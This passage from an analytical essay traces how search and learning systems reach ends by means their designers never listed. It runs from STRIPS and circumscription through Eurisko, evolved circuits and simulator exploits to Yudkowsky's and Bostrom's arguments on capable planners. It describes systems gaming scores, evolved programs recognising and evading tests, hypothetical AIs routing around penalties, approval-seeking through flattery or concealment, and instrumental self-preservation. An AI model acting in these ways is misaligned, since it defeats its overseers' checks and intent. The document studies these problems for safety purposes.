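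Mistakes in the delete list can also lead to unintended plans. If the programmer forgets to put BananasAt(x) on the delete list of Grab, the bananas still hang at B in the model after the monkey has taken them. A planner that has to collect ten bunches will then send the monkey up once and have it grab the same bunch ten times, which is valid and efficient in the model. The search cannot distinguish a real opportunity from an error in the description, so if an error makes a plan look better, the search will favour that plan.

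### The bridge nobody mentioned

John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) used a well-known puzzle to show how many assumptions are left unstated in the formal version of a problem. Three missionaries and three cannibals must all cross a river in a rowing boat that holds two people. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them.

AI researchers usually represent each situation by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The start is 331 and the goal is 000. Only 32 such triples exist, and a program quickly finds a solution in eleven crossings: 331, 220, 321, 300, 311, 110, 221, 020, 031, 010, 021, 000.

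McCarthy imagined giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When you object that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he answers that "they don't say there isn't a bridge". If you rule out bridges, he proposes a helicopter, and if you rule out helicopters, he proposes a winged horse, or that the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two people row. When you give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and after you deal with those objections, that a sea monster might swallow it.

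McCarthy calls this man a dunce, though an inventive one. Whether he deserves the name depends on the end. If the end is to show skill at a puzzle, the bridge is useless. Six people who really had to get across would thank him for it. (The helicopter would do too, if they had one.)

The man has found that the bridge is missing from the list of ways to cross, and the leak is missing from the list of things that can go wrong with a boat. McCarthy called the second gap the *qualification problem*. To state fully when a rowing boat will get you across a river, you would have to write that the oars and rowlocks are present, are unbroken, and fit each other. However many conditions you add, somebody can think of another, and the rule becomes too cumbersome to use long before the list is complete.

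His remedy was *circumscription*, a formal rule for jumping to the conclusion that the things you can show to have some property are the only things that have it. Let A(P) be the known facts, which say something about a property P. For any other property Φ, circumscription lets a program assume that

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x)).

In words, suppose Φ satisfies everything the facts require of P, and whatever has Φ also has P. Then whatever has P also has Φ, so P applies to as few things as the facts allow. If the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, a program can take Φ to be "is A, B or C" and conclude that there are no other blocks. That conclusion no longer follows once the program is also told that D is a block. In ordinary logic, a proof remains valid when premises are added, so logicians call reasoning such as circumscription *non-monotonic*.

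McCarthy writes the rule that a boat can be used to cross the river unless something prevents it, and then circumscribes the things that prevent it. The known facts do not imply a leak or a sea monster, so the program concludes that the boat will work. It rules out a bridge or a helicopter in the same way. If the puzzle had mentioned a bridge a mile upstream, the program could not have ruled out the bridge.

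Circumscription thus gives a program a complete list without anyone searching for what might be missing. The rule operates on sentences and involves no inspection of the river. McCarthy stated that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. He wrote that circumscription seems to be a rule of inference in a puzzle, because by convention a puzzle contains nothing it does not mention or imply, but that in life it is a rule of conjecture. A program that makes a plan on this basis might carry it out at once, or might first look for facts that would change it.

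A designer who relies on a closed list of causes is also circumscribing, that is, assuming that no other causes exist. Outside a puzzle this assumption is only a conjecture, but the designer is using it as a rule of inference.

McCarthy argued that giving the bridge a small probability doesn't avoid the problem, because people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before any bridge or sea monster comes to mind and therefore have nothing to attach a probability to. A careful designer can still reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of". That would stop him from calling an accident impossible, but it wouldn't tell him what to block.

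### Eurisko's fleets

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford, started from concepts he had typed in and produced new ones by modifying and combining them. Its best-known success was in a tournament of the science-fiction war game Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules about weapons, armour, engines and fuel. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that he added 146 concepts by hand for this task, such as "Agility", "Missile" and "Damage". Nobody connected with the program had ever played or watched the game.

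Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and adjusted its rules of thumb after each battle. It scored every concept for usefulness. Energy guns started at 500 out of 1,000 and fell to 100 over many simulated battles, because a ship could buy enough armour to be immune to them. Eurisko also drew a more general rule from their failure, that a weapon which can't hit anything at one range is probably not worth having in quantity. Lenat notes that this was a good rule drawn from a wrong diagnosis, since range was not the main problem with energy guns.

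*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the fleet that Eurisko developed over some 10,000 simulated battles. Most human players brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first battle of the 1981 tournament, the opponent destroyed fifty of these ships in four rounds of fire but lost nineteen of its own and had one left. Eurisko's fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship so agile that no reasonable enemy could hit it. A simulated battle had shown that such a ship was useful when a lifeboat survived for many rounds after its fleet had lost every other ship. Most opponents surrendered within minutes, and Eurisko's fleet won the tournament.

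These means were within the rules. Everybody at the tournament had the same rulebook and could have bought the same ships, so the fleet was a new combination of available ships, though the unarmed ship was perhaps a method others had dismissed. As with the sequences in STRIPS, there were too many possible fleets for anyone to go through.

The organisers then changed the rules. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of proposed changes that survives among Lenat's files, Housman (1982) complains that missiles weighed nothing and launchers could reload forever, and proposes giving each launcher ten missiles. Another proposal would have given every shot at a fighter some chance of hitting, which would have eliminated the unhittable ship. The draft doesn't show which proposals the organisers adopted, but Lenat says the final changes nullified most of the unusual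 features of his 1981 fleet. They also created new ways to combine the rules. The organisers published the changes only a week or so before the 1982 tournament, and Eurisko's new fleet won again. According to Lenat, they then told him they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he withdrew.

The organisers removed exploits one at a time but did not change the players' motive or the size of the rulebook. Human players were also finding gaps in the rules. Housman complains that some used robot pilots to get around the limit on pilots, and that others bought single batteries of weapons, which they did not intend to fire, to benefit from a rule about damage.

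Lenat left Eurisko running overnight and read the results in the morning, encouraging the ideas that looked fruitful and removing mistakes. Johnson quotes Lenat's estimate that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40%, and that neither could have won alone. Eurisko came up with the innovative designs, including some whose value it missed but Lenat recognised.

In *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a LessWrong forum discussion, contributors suspect that even 40% is generous. Lenat had a reason to promote his software, and he never released its source code. They also suggest that the game may have been easy to beat for anyone who could simulate thousands of battles while others rolled dice. Settling this would require giving a person the same simulator without Eurisko's heuristics and seeing what fleet they designed.

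The published descriptions of the fleet also conflict. A Hacker News commenter, jonoff, pointed out that in a 2009 *New Yorker* article Lenat remembered ships with powerful weapons, no defence and no mobility. Spinward Flow, a member of a Traveller forum, quotes a guess that the 1981 fleet was slow and armoured and the 1982 fleet fast and unarmoured, which would explain why Lenat remembered no defence but not why he remembered no mobility. Eurisko is decent evidence that a person and a program together found a means the experts had overlooked, but weak evidence of what the program could do unaided.

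Johnson describes a heuristic that Eurisko discovered, whose usefulness score kept rising although it did nothing useful. It searched for concepts with high scores and entered its own name as their creator, which gave it the credit. It could do this because Lenat had stored heuristics as concepts, with slots that other heuristics could read and change. The program's records were therefore part of the domain it searched. In STRIPS, no operator could alter the planner's records, so no plan could do anything similar.

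### Evolved circuits

All the means so far came from written descriptions, either of a room or of a war game. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, ran a search that tested its candidates on a real chip. It was a field-programmable gate array, whose logic cells a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. In the experiment he published in 1996, he allowed the search 100 cells and no clock. Designing such a circuit is hard for a person because each cell reacts within billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Without a clock, the circuit has to bridge that gap through its own wiring.

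The search was an *evolutionary algorithm*, which imitates breeding. It starts with random strings of bits, loads each one onto the chip, and scores how well the resulting circuit separates the tones. It then copies the better strings with random changes and repeats the process with the copies. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that after 5,000 generations Thompson had a circuit that distinguished the tones perfectly. To find out how it worked, he disabled the cells with no connection to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but the circuit performed worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to subtle electromagnetic coupling between cells that were not wired together. The circuit also depended on the temperature of the laboratory and on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip.

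In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported another unexpected result. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady rhythm of its own, on a board of transistors joined by programmable switches. One circuit instead worked as a radio receiver. It used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and produced the oscillation they were rewarding by amplifying a signal from nearby computers.

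These searches could use causes missing from the designers' model because they did not use that model to judge candidates. STRIPS can judge a plan only by what its model predicts, so an effect missing from the model can't make any plan look better. Thompson's search ranked circuits by their performance measured on the bench. Heat, stray coupling and radio waves all affect that performance, so if a random change happened to exploit one of them, the circuit scored higher and left more copies. This could happen even if Thompson was unaware of the effect and the program contained no description of it.

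Engineers normally keep *m* and *r* close together by following rules. For example, they use a clock so that every signal has time to settle into a clean 0 or 1 before anything reads it. These rules make a circuit predictable by excluding most of what the silicon can do. Thompson deliberately left them out of his search.

A method found by measurement is known to work only under the conditions of the measurement. The tone circuit failed when the room was too warm, and the radio would have gone silent if somebody had switched off the computers. Unlike the search, an engineer who understood the coupling could have worked out when to rely on it.

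The radio is also a reason to doubt that controlling what goes into the system makes a list safe. Bird and Layzell had given their circuit no sensor for anything outside the board, but the search built one from copper tracks that were there for another purpose.

### Searches inside simulators

Most evolutionary searches run in a simulator because it is faster than physical testing. The score is then a third quantity, *s(c)*, the performance the simulator calculates for candidate *c*. Like STRIPS, the simulator relies on a model, but this model is large and its programmers seldom know everything it implies. A search that ranks candidates by *s* will find good designs, but also designs for which *s* is much higher than their real performance.

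Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt tried in 1997 to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier. An aircraft hooks a cable, and the controller varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stopped the aircraft with little stress on the airframe and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force so large that the number exceeded what the computer's memory could hold and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress. The case resembles that of the monkey with its ten bunches of bananas, except that here the mistake was in the arithmetic.

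In another case, from a 1997 class at the University of Texas, students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe against each other on an infinite board. One student had evolved a neural network whose output could name squares extremely far away. The network won many games by playing such a square immediately. The opposing programs expanded their stored board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The move was legal, but its effect on the board was irrelevant to the win. It worked by exhausting the opponent's memory, which the rules of tic-tac-toe do not mention.

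Some of the surprises were good solutions. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so they searched a simulator for the fastest gait at every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. In one combination, all six feet touched the ground 0% of the time. The team had assumed that no robot could walk this way, and they were pleased when the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

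In another experiment from the collection, Charles Ofria tried to stop mutations from making small self-copying programs copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then rose, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying when they received them. Ofria then drew the test inputs the same way as in the normal environment. The rates kept rising, because some programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and afterwards half of its copies could still multiply faster.

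Ofria's final repair worked. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removed any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This checked the outcome itself, so it didn't matter which means a program used. His earlier repairs had improved a test that stood in for the outcome. Parliament could also check the outcome directly, with its voyage to the West Indies. Many designers can't rely on such a check, because they can't let the outcome they fear happen even once.

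### Why anecdotes give no rate

These stories can't show whether evolutionary searches usually produce results their designers did not foresee, because nobody counted the searches that went as expected. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because many cases never reach print. Researchers commonly treat a surprise as a bug, fix it and publish the experiment that worked. Lehman and colleagues think the most common kind of surprise is a score that rewards something its author did not intend. They run such searches professionally, so their opinion is informed, but they rank kinds of surprise without estimating how many searches produce one. They also warn that readers who already know the answer tend to overrate how easy it was to foresee.

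The anecdotes are much better evidence for the weak thesis, because they come from the people who wrote the software and were surprised by it, and many include a later analysis of the mechanism.

### How little intelligence it takes

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) uses the example of Deep Blue to argue that nobody can predict every decision of a system smarter than any person. Even if he is right, a search can find an unanticipated means without generality or high intelligence. Thompson's program was not smarter than Thompson. It had no concept of a tone or a circuit, its changes were random, and it could only rearrange the bits for one corner of one chip. It still arrived at a mechanism that, according to Lehman and colleagues, a human designer would not have considered.

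Thompson's program did have thousands of easily run trials, a score for each one, and a domain with properties its designer had not described. Eurisko's 10,000 battles used only computer time, and a circuit that failed to separate the tones did no damage. Blind search is of little use where each trial is expensive or a failure is disastrous; it could not have produced Haber's ammonia process, for example, because that would have meant building 5,000 generations of random factories.

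A planner with a good model needs fewer trials because it can reject most failures before trying them. STRIPS could plan this way, but only with the causes it had been given. The evolved circuits used causes that nobody had specified, but evolution had to find them by trial and error. Neither method could do what Szilard did in 1933, when he reasoned from the recently discovered neutron to a nuclear chain reaction that nobody had ever seen.

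## The argument about general intelligence, 2008–2016

A planner that could reason as Szilard did would not need thousands of trials, and it could use causes that nobody had typed in. Between 2008 and 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued that a sufficiently general AI would be such a planner, and that its designers should not expect to foresee how it would reach its end. He spread the argument over essays, a technical report and articles on Arbital. It has five steps:

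1. General intelligence is the ability to search for means across many domains.
2. A planner with this ability can reach an old end through causes that the people who set the end did not know about, or did not connect with it.
3. Almost every real domain is rich, so there are many such causes and nobody can list them all.
4. A more capable planner considers more of these options and judges them better, so the means it prefers will often be missing from its designers' list.
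5. People can therefore predict what a capable planner will bring about better than they can predict how, and if they block the means they have thought of, it will turn to others.

The weak thesis follows from the first three steps. The fourth step is close to the strong thesis and needs more support than Yudkowsky gave it.

### Search across domains

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation here means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue could steer chessboards towards wins against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could steer nothing else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The word "efficient" distinguishes engineering from natural selection, which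 also works across many domains but much more slowly.

Yudkowsky used lighting as an example of reaching an old end through a new domain. People now dig miles into the ground for geothermal energy to light their homes. They want what ancient candle makers wanted, he wrote, but they get it through "parts of reality" that those candle makers did not suspect existed. A candle maker asked for ways to make light would list only things to burn, and a planner that also knew geology would have no reason to keep to that list.

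K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, rejected the assumption that advanced AI has to be a single agent pursuing a goal across many domains. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", in which many separate systems each perform a bounded task. One of those tasks is to develop new services under human guidance. Translation, one of his examples, shows that broad knowledge does not require a broad task. A superb translation system might draw on knowledge of geology, law and cookery, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. Drexler also argues that strong optimisation is itself a constraint, because a system heavily optimised for one task has little room to do anything else.

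If Drexler is right, AI could become extremely capable overall without containing any planner that can choose its means from the whole world. But a system with a bounded task can still find means its designers did not list. Thompson's search had a task as narrow as any service's, confined to one corner of one chip. That limited the harm it could do, but it still surprised people by using stray coupling between cells. Drexler says that services mitigate the problem of controlling general agents without solving it, and that the conditions for keeping services from behaving like an agent need further study.

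He also argues that general agents would offer no compelling advantage over services. That is a forecast about what people will choose to build, and it could be wrong even if bounded services are as capable as he thinks. An owner may find it easier to give one system the whole job than to divide it among twenty.

### Rich domains and physical law

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists a dozen ways to win a real game of chess. A player could bribe the referees, choose moves that this particular opponent is likely to misread, drug the opponent, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. In the most extravagant example, a machine makes a badly designed circuit act as a radio, gets onto a nearby wireless network, and builds a smarter agent there to rearrange the world so that it looks as if the machine had won. The first step has a precedent, since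 Bird and Layzell's oscillator had become a radio by 2002, but the rest is speculation.

Arbital argues that such options exist almost everywhere because most things in the world affect many other things. The article also notes that some effects are useless to a planner. A pebble thrown on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the moon, but nobody can isolate an effect of the pebble that they could control. A domain is therefore rich only if a planner can use some of its many connections.

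The article's precise claim is also more modest than its title. It is that people should assign a probability of at least one in three to cognitive uncontainability for any superintelligence with more complicated options than a machine that only reports whether statements in set theory have proofs. A one-in-three chance is high enough to matter when lives depend on a list of options being complete, but too low to support the word "usually" in the strong thesis.

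Some critics think physics rules out many of the means a capable planner might otherwise find. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had claimed that the future after superhuman AI is unknowable. Yampolskiy quotes a reply by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought it ridiculous to say that nobody can make useful predictions about it. Nielsen wrote that people can at the very least work on excluding possibilities, using the laws of physics as one basis. Yampolskiy also reprints an argument from the absence of visible aliens. If faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why no aliens have arrived, so their absence is weak evidence that even the most capable agents can't travel faster than light.

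Nielsen's point is strongest where a law limits the outcome whatever the means. A planner running on a sealed battery cannot use more energy than the battery holds, and its designers can rely on that limit without listing the planner's possible methods. A law that excludes only one mechanism is much less useful to them, because the planner may reach the same outcome another way. For example, no chemical reaction turns lead into gold, but a planner whose goal is to obtain gold can buy it.

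Physical law is also little help with means that work through people, which make up half of Arbital's ways to win at chess. No known law tightly limits what a clever talker can persuade someone to do. Yampolskiy reprints a passage that gives human psychology as the example of a complicated domain with many unknown pathways, where the exploits already discovered often seemed very surprising.

### How often the best means is off the list

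Even in a rich domain, a planner with many unlisted options might prefer a listed one. A simple model, not taken from Yudkowsky or his critics, shows what the strong thesis requires. Suppose there are *n* possible means to an end, and their values are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The designers have listed *k* of them, without favoring the better ones. Each of the *n* means is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the best one is not on the list is 1 − *k*/*n*.

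Suppose the designers list 90 means. If there are 100 in all, the best is off the list with probability 10%. If there are 1,000, the probability for the same list is 91%. The designers may not know which case they are in, because they can count the means they listed (*k*) but not the total (*n*). A planner that can search more of the world raises *n*, so in this model the list becomes less likely to include the best means as the planner improves, which is what the strong thesis claims.

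The probability tells us nothing about how much better the unlisted means is, which depends on the distribution. Take values spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of *n* draws is then *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, which is already close to 1 for a short list. Now take a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, in which the chance that a means is worth more than *v* is 1/*v*² for any *v* above 1. Most means are then worth little and a few are worth a great deal. The best of *n* draws is typically near the value that only one draw in *n* exceeds, so it grows like the square root of *n*. (Its average is about √(π*n*).)

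| Distribution of values | Average best of the 90 listed | Average best of all 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 1.01 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 16.8 | 56.1 | 3.3 |

In the uniform case, a planner gains only about 1% by leaving the list, so it would not search if searching took a little effort. In the Pareto case, leaving the list more than triples its result. Lighting looks more like the Pareto case, since a compact fluorescent bulb gives nearly 700 times as much light per watt as a spermaceti candle. Raising bread may be closer to the uniform case.

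Several of the model's assumptions are false, most importantly that designers list means without regard to their value. People list what they know to work, and the standard means to a common end have usually outperformed many alternatives. Suppose the values still follow the Pareto distribution, but each listed means is worth *c* times as much as it would be if unlisted. The probability that the best means is unlisted is then roughly (*n* − *k*) / (*n* − *k* + *c*²*k*). With 90 means listed out of 1,000, this probability falls from 91% to about 53% if listed means are three times as good on average, and to about 9% if they are ten times as good.

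Means are not independent either. If the 1,000 means are ten equally good variants on each of 100 methods, and the list includes at least one variant of 90 methods, the chance of missing the best method is back to 10%. The model also assumes that the planner examines every option and judges it correctly. A real planner chooses the option with the highest *estimated* value, and the highest of 1,000 estimates is quite likely to be an overestimate.

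Yudkowsky's premises therefore don't establish whether the strong thesis holds for a given goal. That depends mainly on how much the possible means differ in quality and how thoroughly people have already searched them. The thesis is most plausible for goals that people have only recently begun to pursue or for which a few means are far better than the rest.

### Whether capability lies on one scale

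Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no single scale on which every planner becomes "more capable". They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Yudkowsky's definition. But there are enormously many goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to weigh success at one against success at another. For example, a chess program can submit a chess move but cannot find its way to city hall, and the reverse is true of a self-driving car.

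Some writers expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", better than people in some domains and worse in others. Even within one domain, it may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. If so, an advanced planner may miss a means that any of its designers would have thought of, while finding one that none of them would. And if intelligence is not a single quantity, no one can say in general that planners become less predictable as they become more intelligent.

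Yudkowsky's argument still holds if it is reworded, since it requires only a planner that is better than particular people at finding means to a particular end. In one way, strangeness makes surprise more likely. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss images altered so slightly that people see no difference, but image-recognition programs mislabel them. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features that people can't see. A planner that chose its actions by such features could easily surprise its designers.

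### Predicting the win without the moves

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses chess to explain why people can foresee a capable planner's result but not its means. In its example, Kasparov plays Mr. G, a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. If he had to guess either player's move in a given position, he could only pick the one that looks best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. He still expects Kasparov to win, a prediction the final position can prove wrong, because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and trusts him to be good at it.

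The same essay describes a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that the car will end up at the airport without knowing whether he will turn left or right at the next junction. You would make the same prediction if he lived in another part of town and took different streets.

Unpredictable moves can come from chance as well as skill. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines writing down, for any chess position, how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move. A computer then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Yudkowsky's forecast for the next move is the same against either opponent, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. If the computer makes a move he thought very unlikely, he expects it to be a blunder, but if Kasparov makes the same move, he assumes Kasparov saw something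 he didn't.

A reviewer can reasonably take an odd step in a weak system's plan for a mistake. If the system is strong, the step is more likely to serve the goal in some way the reviewer hasn't noticed, though that doesn't make it safe.

If we know an agent's goal exactly, then as we become surer that the agent is highly capable, we become surer of the result and less sure of its moves. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after Vinge. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* notes an exception for domains where we know the optimal strategy, such as tic-tac-toe.

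Yampolskiy turns the point about Deep Blue into a general proof, since anyone who could predict every decision of a superintelligence would be as smart as it is. The proof does not rule out partial prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can still do better than chance. Even Yudkowsky, who played about two games of chess a year, could predict that Kasparov would not make a move that let Yudkowsky checkmate him on the next turn. Someone could also predict a program perfectly by running a copy of it, without being as smart as the program.

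Richard, a commenter on *Belief in Intelligence*, objected that knowing the result without knowing the actions is unremarkable. If he sets a thermostat to 20 °C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He wrote that all control systems are like this, because they select each action to produce the result.

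Richard is right, and his thermostat example shows a gap in the argument. A thermostat's owner cannot foresee its actions but knows all its means, because it can only switch the heating on or off. Similarly, Kasparov's moves are all on the list of legal chess moves. Chess on the board therefore supports only the claim that a capable planner's moves are hard to foresee. To show that planners find means missing from a closed list, Yudkowsky also needs the premise that real domains are rich.

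### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky expected designers who could foresee the end but not the means to fail if they let the planner pursue the end and forbade bad means as they came up. He contrasted such a planner with the nuclear pile in Chicago, which Fermi's team controlled with rods covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium. The pile's uranium bricks didn't try to push a rod out again, but a rational agent tries to get around an obstacle unless its preferences forbid it.

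Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates the problem with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When its programmers make it more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. They penalise heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise all prohibited drugs, so it considers researching a new one. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, so it plans to build a separate machine to do that, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later, when it is too capable for the programmers to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

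In symbols, the AI's preferences in round *i* are a function U_i, and the best option it can reach is X_i. The programmers dislike X_i, so they write a penalty P_i and add it:

U_(i+1) = U_i + P_i.

The AI's best option under U_(i+1) now looks acceptable. Then the AI becomes more capable and gains more options. One of them, X_(i+1), is very similar to X_i but falls just outside the penalty, so the programmers have to write P_(i+1).

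In an invented example of how this happens, the programmers first subtract 100 from heroin's score, then 100 from the score of every other drug on the prohibited list.

| Option | U_1 | U_2 | U_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Give heroin | 90 | −10 | −10 |
| Give cocaine | 80 | 80 | −20 |
| Give a drug nobody has invented yet | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Under U_3, the AI tells jokes until it thinks of inventing a drug. Anyone who tests it before then will find that it behaves well. The penalties lowered the scores of particular drugs, but drugs in general still score highly because U rewards happy brain states however they come about. The next-best option tends to resemble the blocked one because similar actions tend to have similar effects, though this isn't guaranteed.

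Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem. One is that the AI chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which an option similar to the blocked one can meet the same criterion. Another is that the domain is too rich for us to check every alternative. If we forbid an agent to take the centre in tic-tac-toe, we can confirm that none of the other eight squares serves the same purpose, but nobody can check every chemical and trick that might have the same effect as heroin.

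The remaining precondition is that the programmers have not managed to tell the AI exactly what is valuable in the domain. Programmers don't have to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning, because the rules define checkmate exactly. Arbital contrasts this with an imaginary early chess program that, for some strange reason, keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that, it may start throwing the queen onto the left edge.

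The instruction "make them happy, but not in some weird way" is more complicated than people often feel it should be. Arbital compares it with the word "poisonous", which is short although the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape. The phrase "weird way" covers a similarly complicated set of outcomes. A planner could not learn the boundary of that set from a handful of forbidden examples, just as it could not learn what happiness is from pictures of smiling faces. If the planner already had a complete concept of "low value", a single instruction to avoid it would make patches unnecessary.

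Some evidence of the pattern comes from people. Arbital observes that when lawmakers ban a profitable practice, it is very often replaced by a similar one that barely stays within the letter of the law, though the article cites no cases. The organisers of the Traveller tournament had the same experience when they rewrote their rules and Eurisko won again. These examples show that the pattern occurs, but not how many patches work.

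Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to the article that anyone is unlikely to build such a system. He thought it looked "totally doomed" to maximise something while using an improvised penalty to rule out some of the bad solutions. He expected reasonable people to mostly explore designs that work, or that fail for subtle reasons, rather than repair a plainly unworkable one. He read the story as a good argument against giving an AI an explicit, directly defined goal, and was not sure that he and Yudkowsky really disagreed.

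Yudkowsky replied by suggesting that they disagreed about whether the advanced agents that matter will choose actions for their consequences, or maximise anything over a rich space of options. He thought they would. He guessed that Christiano thought otherwise because of "approval agents", Christiano's proposal for systems that do what an overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky expected that these too would turn out to maximise over a rich space at some point, once somebody worked out the design in detail. He also said he would edit the article to make the preconditions explicit.

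Christiano thus accepts that patching fails under Arbital's preconditions but doubts that serious designs will meet them. Yudkowsky is more convincing when he argues that a system can maximise something even if nobody has written down a goal. An agent that picks whichever action would get the highest approval will choose flattery or concealment if that is what wins it. Neither of them offered evidence about what people will build. People who already depend on a system may well patch it, as the tournament organisers did, because they cannot easily start again. Arbital recommends letting the AI choose only among approved kinds of strategy.

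### Convergent instrumental goals

People may be able to predict what kinds of means a planner will use even when they can't predict the details. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that certain instrumental goals are useful for almost any end, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent has a reason to preserve itself so that it can keep working toward its end. It also has a reason to keep that end, because if the end changed, the agent would stop working toward the original one. The other instrumental goals Bostrom describes are better thinking, better technology, and more resources such as energy and matter.

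He adds that although we can expect such an agent to seek resources, its behaviour is not easy to predict. A superintelligence could pursue resources through clever and counterintuitive plans, possibly using physical phenomena that nobody has discovered.

Arbital defines the idea more formally. A class of strategies X is convergent if, for the great majority of simply describable goals, the best strategy an agent can find falls within X. The article suggests 90% of goals as an arbitrary threshold. In its example, a traveller lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. He has no idea what it makes, but he can guess that someone built it, because moving materials and power efficiently would help with a very wide range of goals.

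Predictions about which strategies a capable agent will use are safest for broad classes of strategy. To show that a strategy is convergent, we must show that it beats the alternatives, not just that it beats doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but a sensible traveller won't buy it if another seller charges $400. Acquiring resources has few serious alternatives, but there are many ways to do it other than mining with pickaxes. A narrow strategy can still set a lower limit on what an agent will achieve. If we can see how an unopposed superintelligence could make 10^55 paperclips, we should expect one whose goal is to make paperclips to make at least that many, by this method or a better one.

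Designers could therefore add "it will try to get more computing power" to their list without working out how the system would do it. This helps most where they can measure the resource directly. An electricity meter, for instance, registers any extra electricity a system draws, whatever the system uses it for. If designers can only forbid the behaviour by describing it, the planner may again find an option that the description doesn't quite cover.

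Drexler argues that not all goals give rise to these instrumental goals, and that systems with bounded goals could together provide every service people want. Bostrom thinks even a very limited goal might not be enough to prevent such instrumental goals. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use extra resources to count them again and again. Each count brings less benefit than the last, but the agent continues as long as it has no better use for the resources.

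A modest goal limits the resources an agent seeks only if the agent also counts using them as a loss. Suppose success is worth 1, the chance of an undetected fault is 1%, and each check finds and repairs nine-tenths of the remaining faults. The first three checks then add 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.00009 to the expected value. An agent that doesn't count checks as a loss never has a reason to stop checking, while one that counts each check as a loss of 0.0005 stops after two.

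## Game-playing and reinforcement-learning agents, 2016–2022

While alignment theorists argued about hypothetical planners, other researchers trained agents by *reinforcement learning*. An agent acts in an environment, usually a game or a simulator, and receives a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. At first the agent acts almost at random. After each batch of *episodes*, or rounds of play, the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than usual and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose an agent is rewarded for opening a door that opens only when pulled, and at first it pushes half the time and pulls half the time. Each success makes pulling more likely, until the agent hardly ever pushes. Its programmers chose the reward and the possible actions, but they never told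 it to pull. As with Thompson's evolved circuits, training keeps behaviours that score well, whether or not anyone knows why they work.

### AlphaGo's move 37

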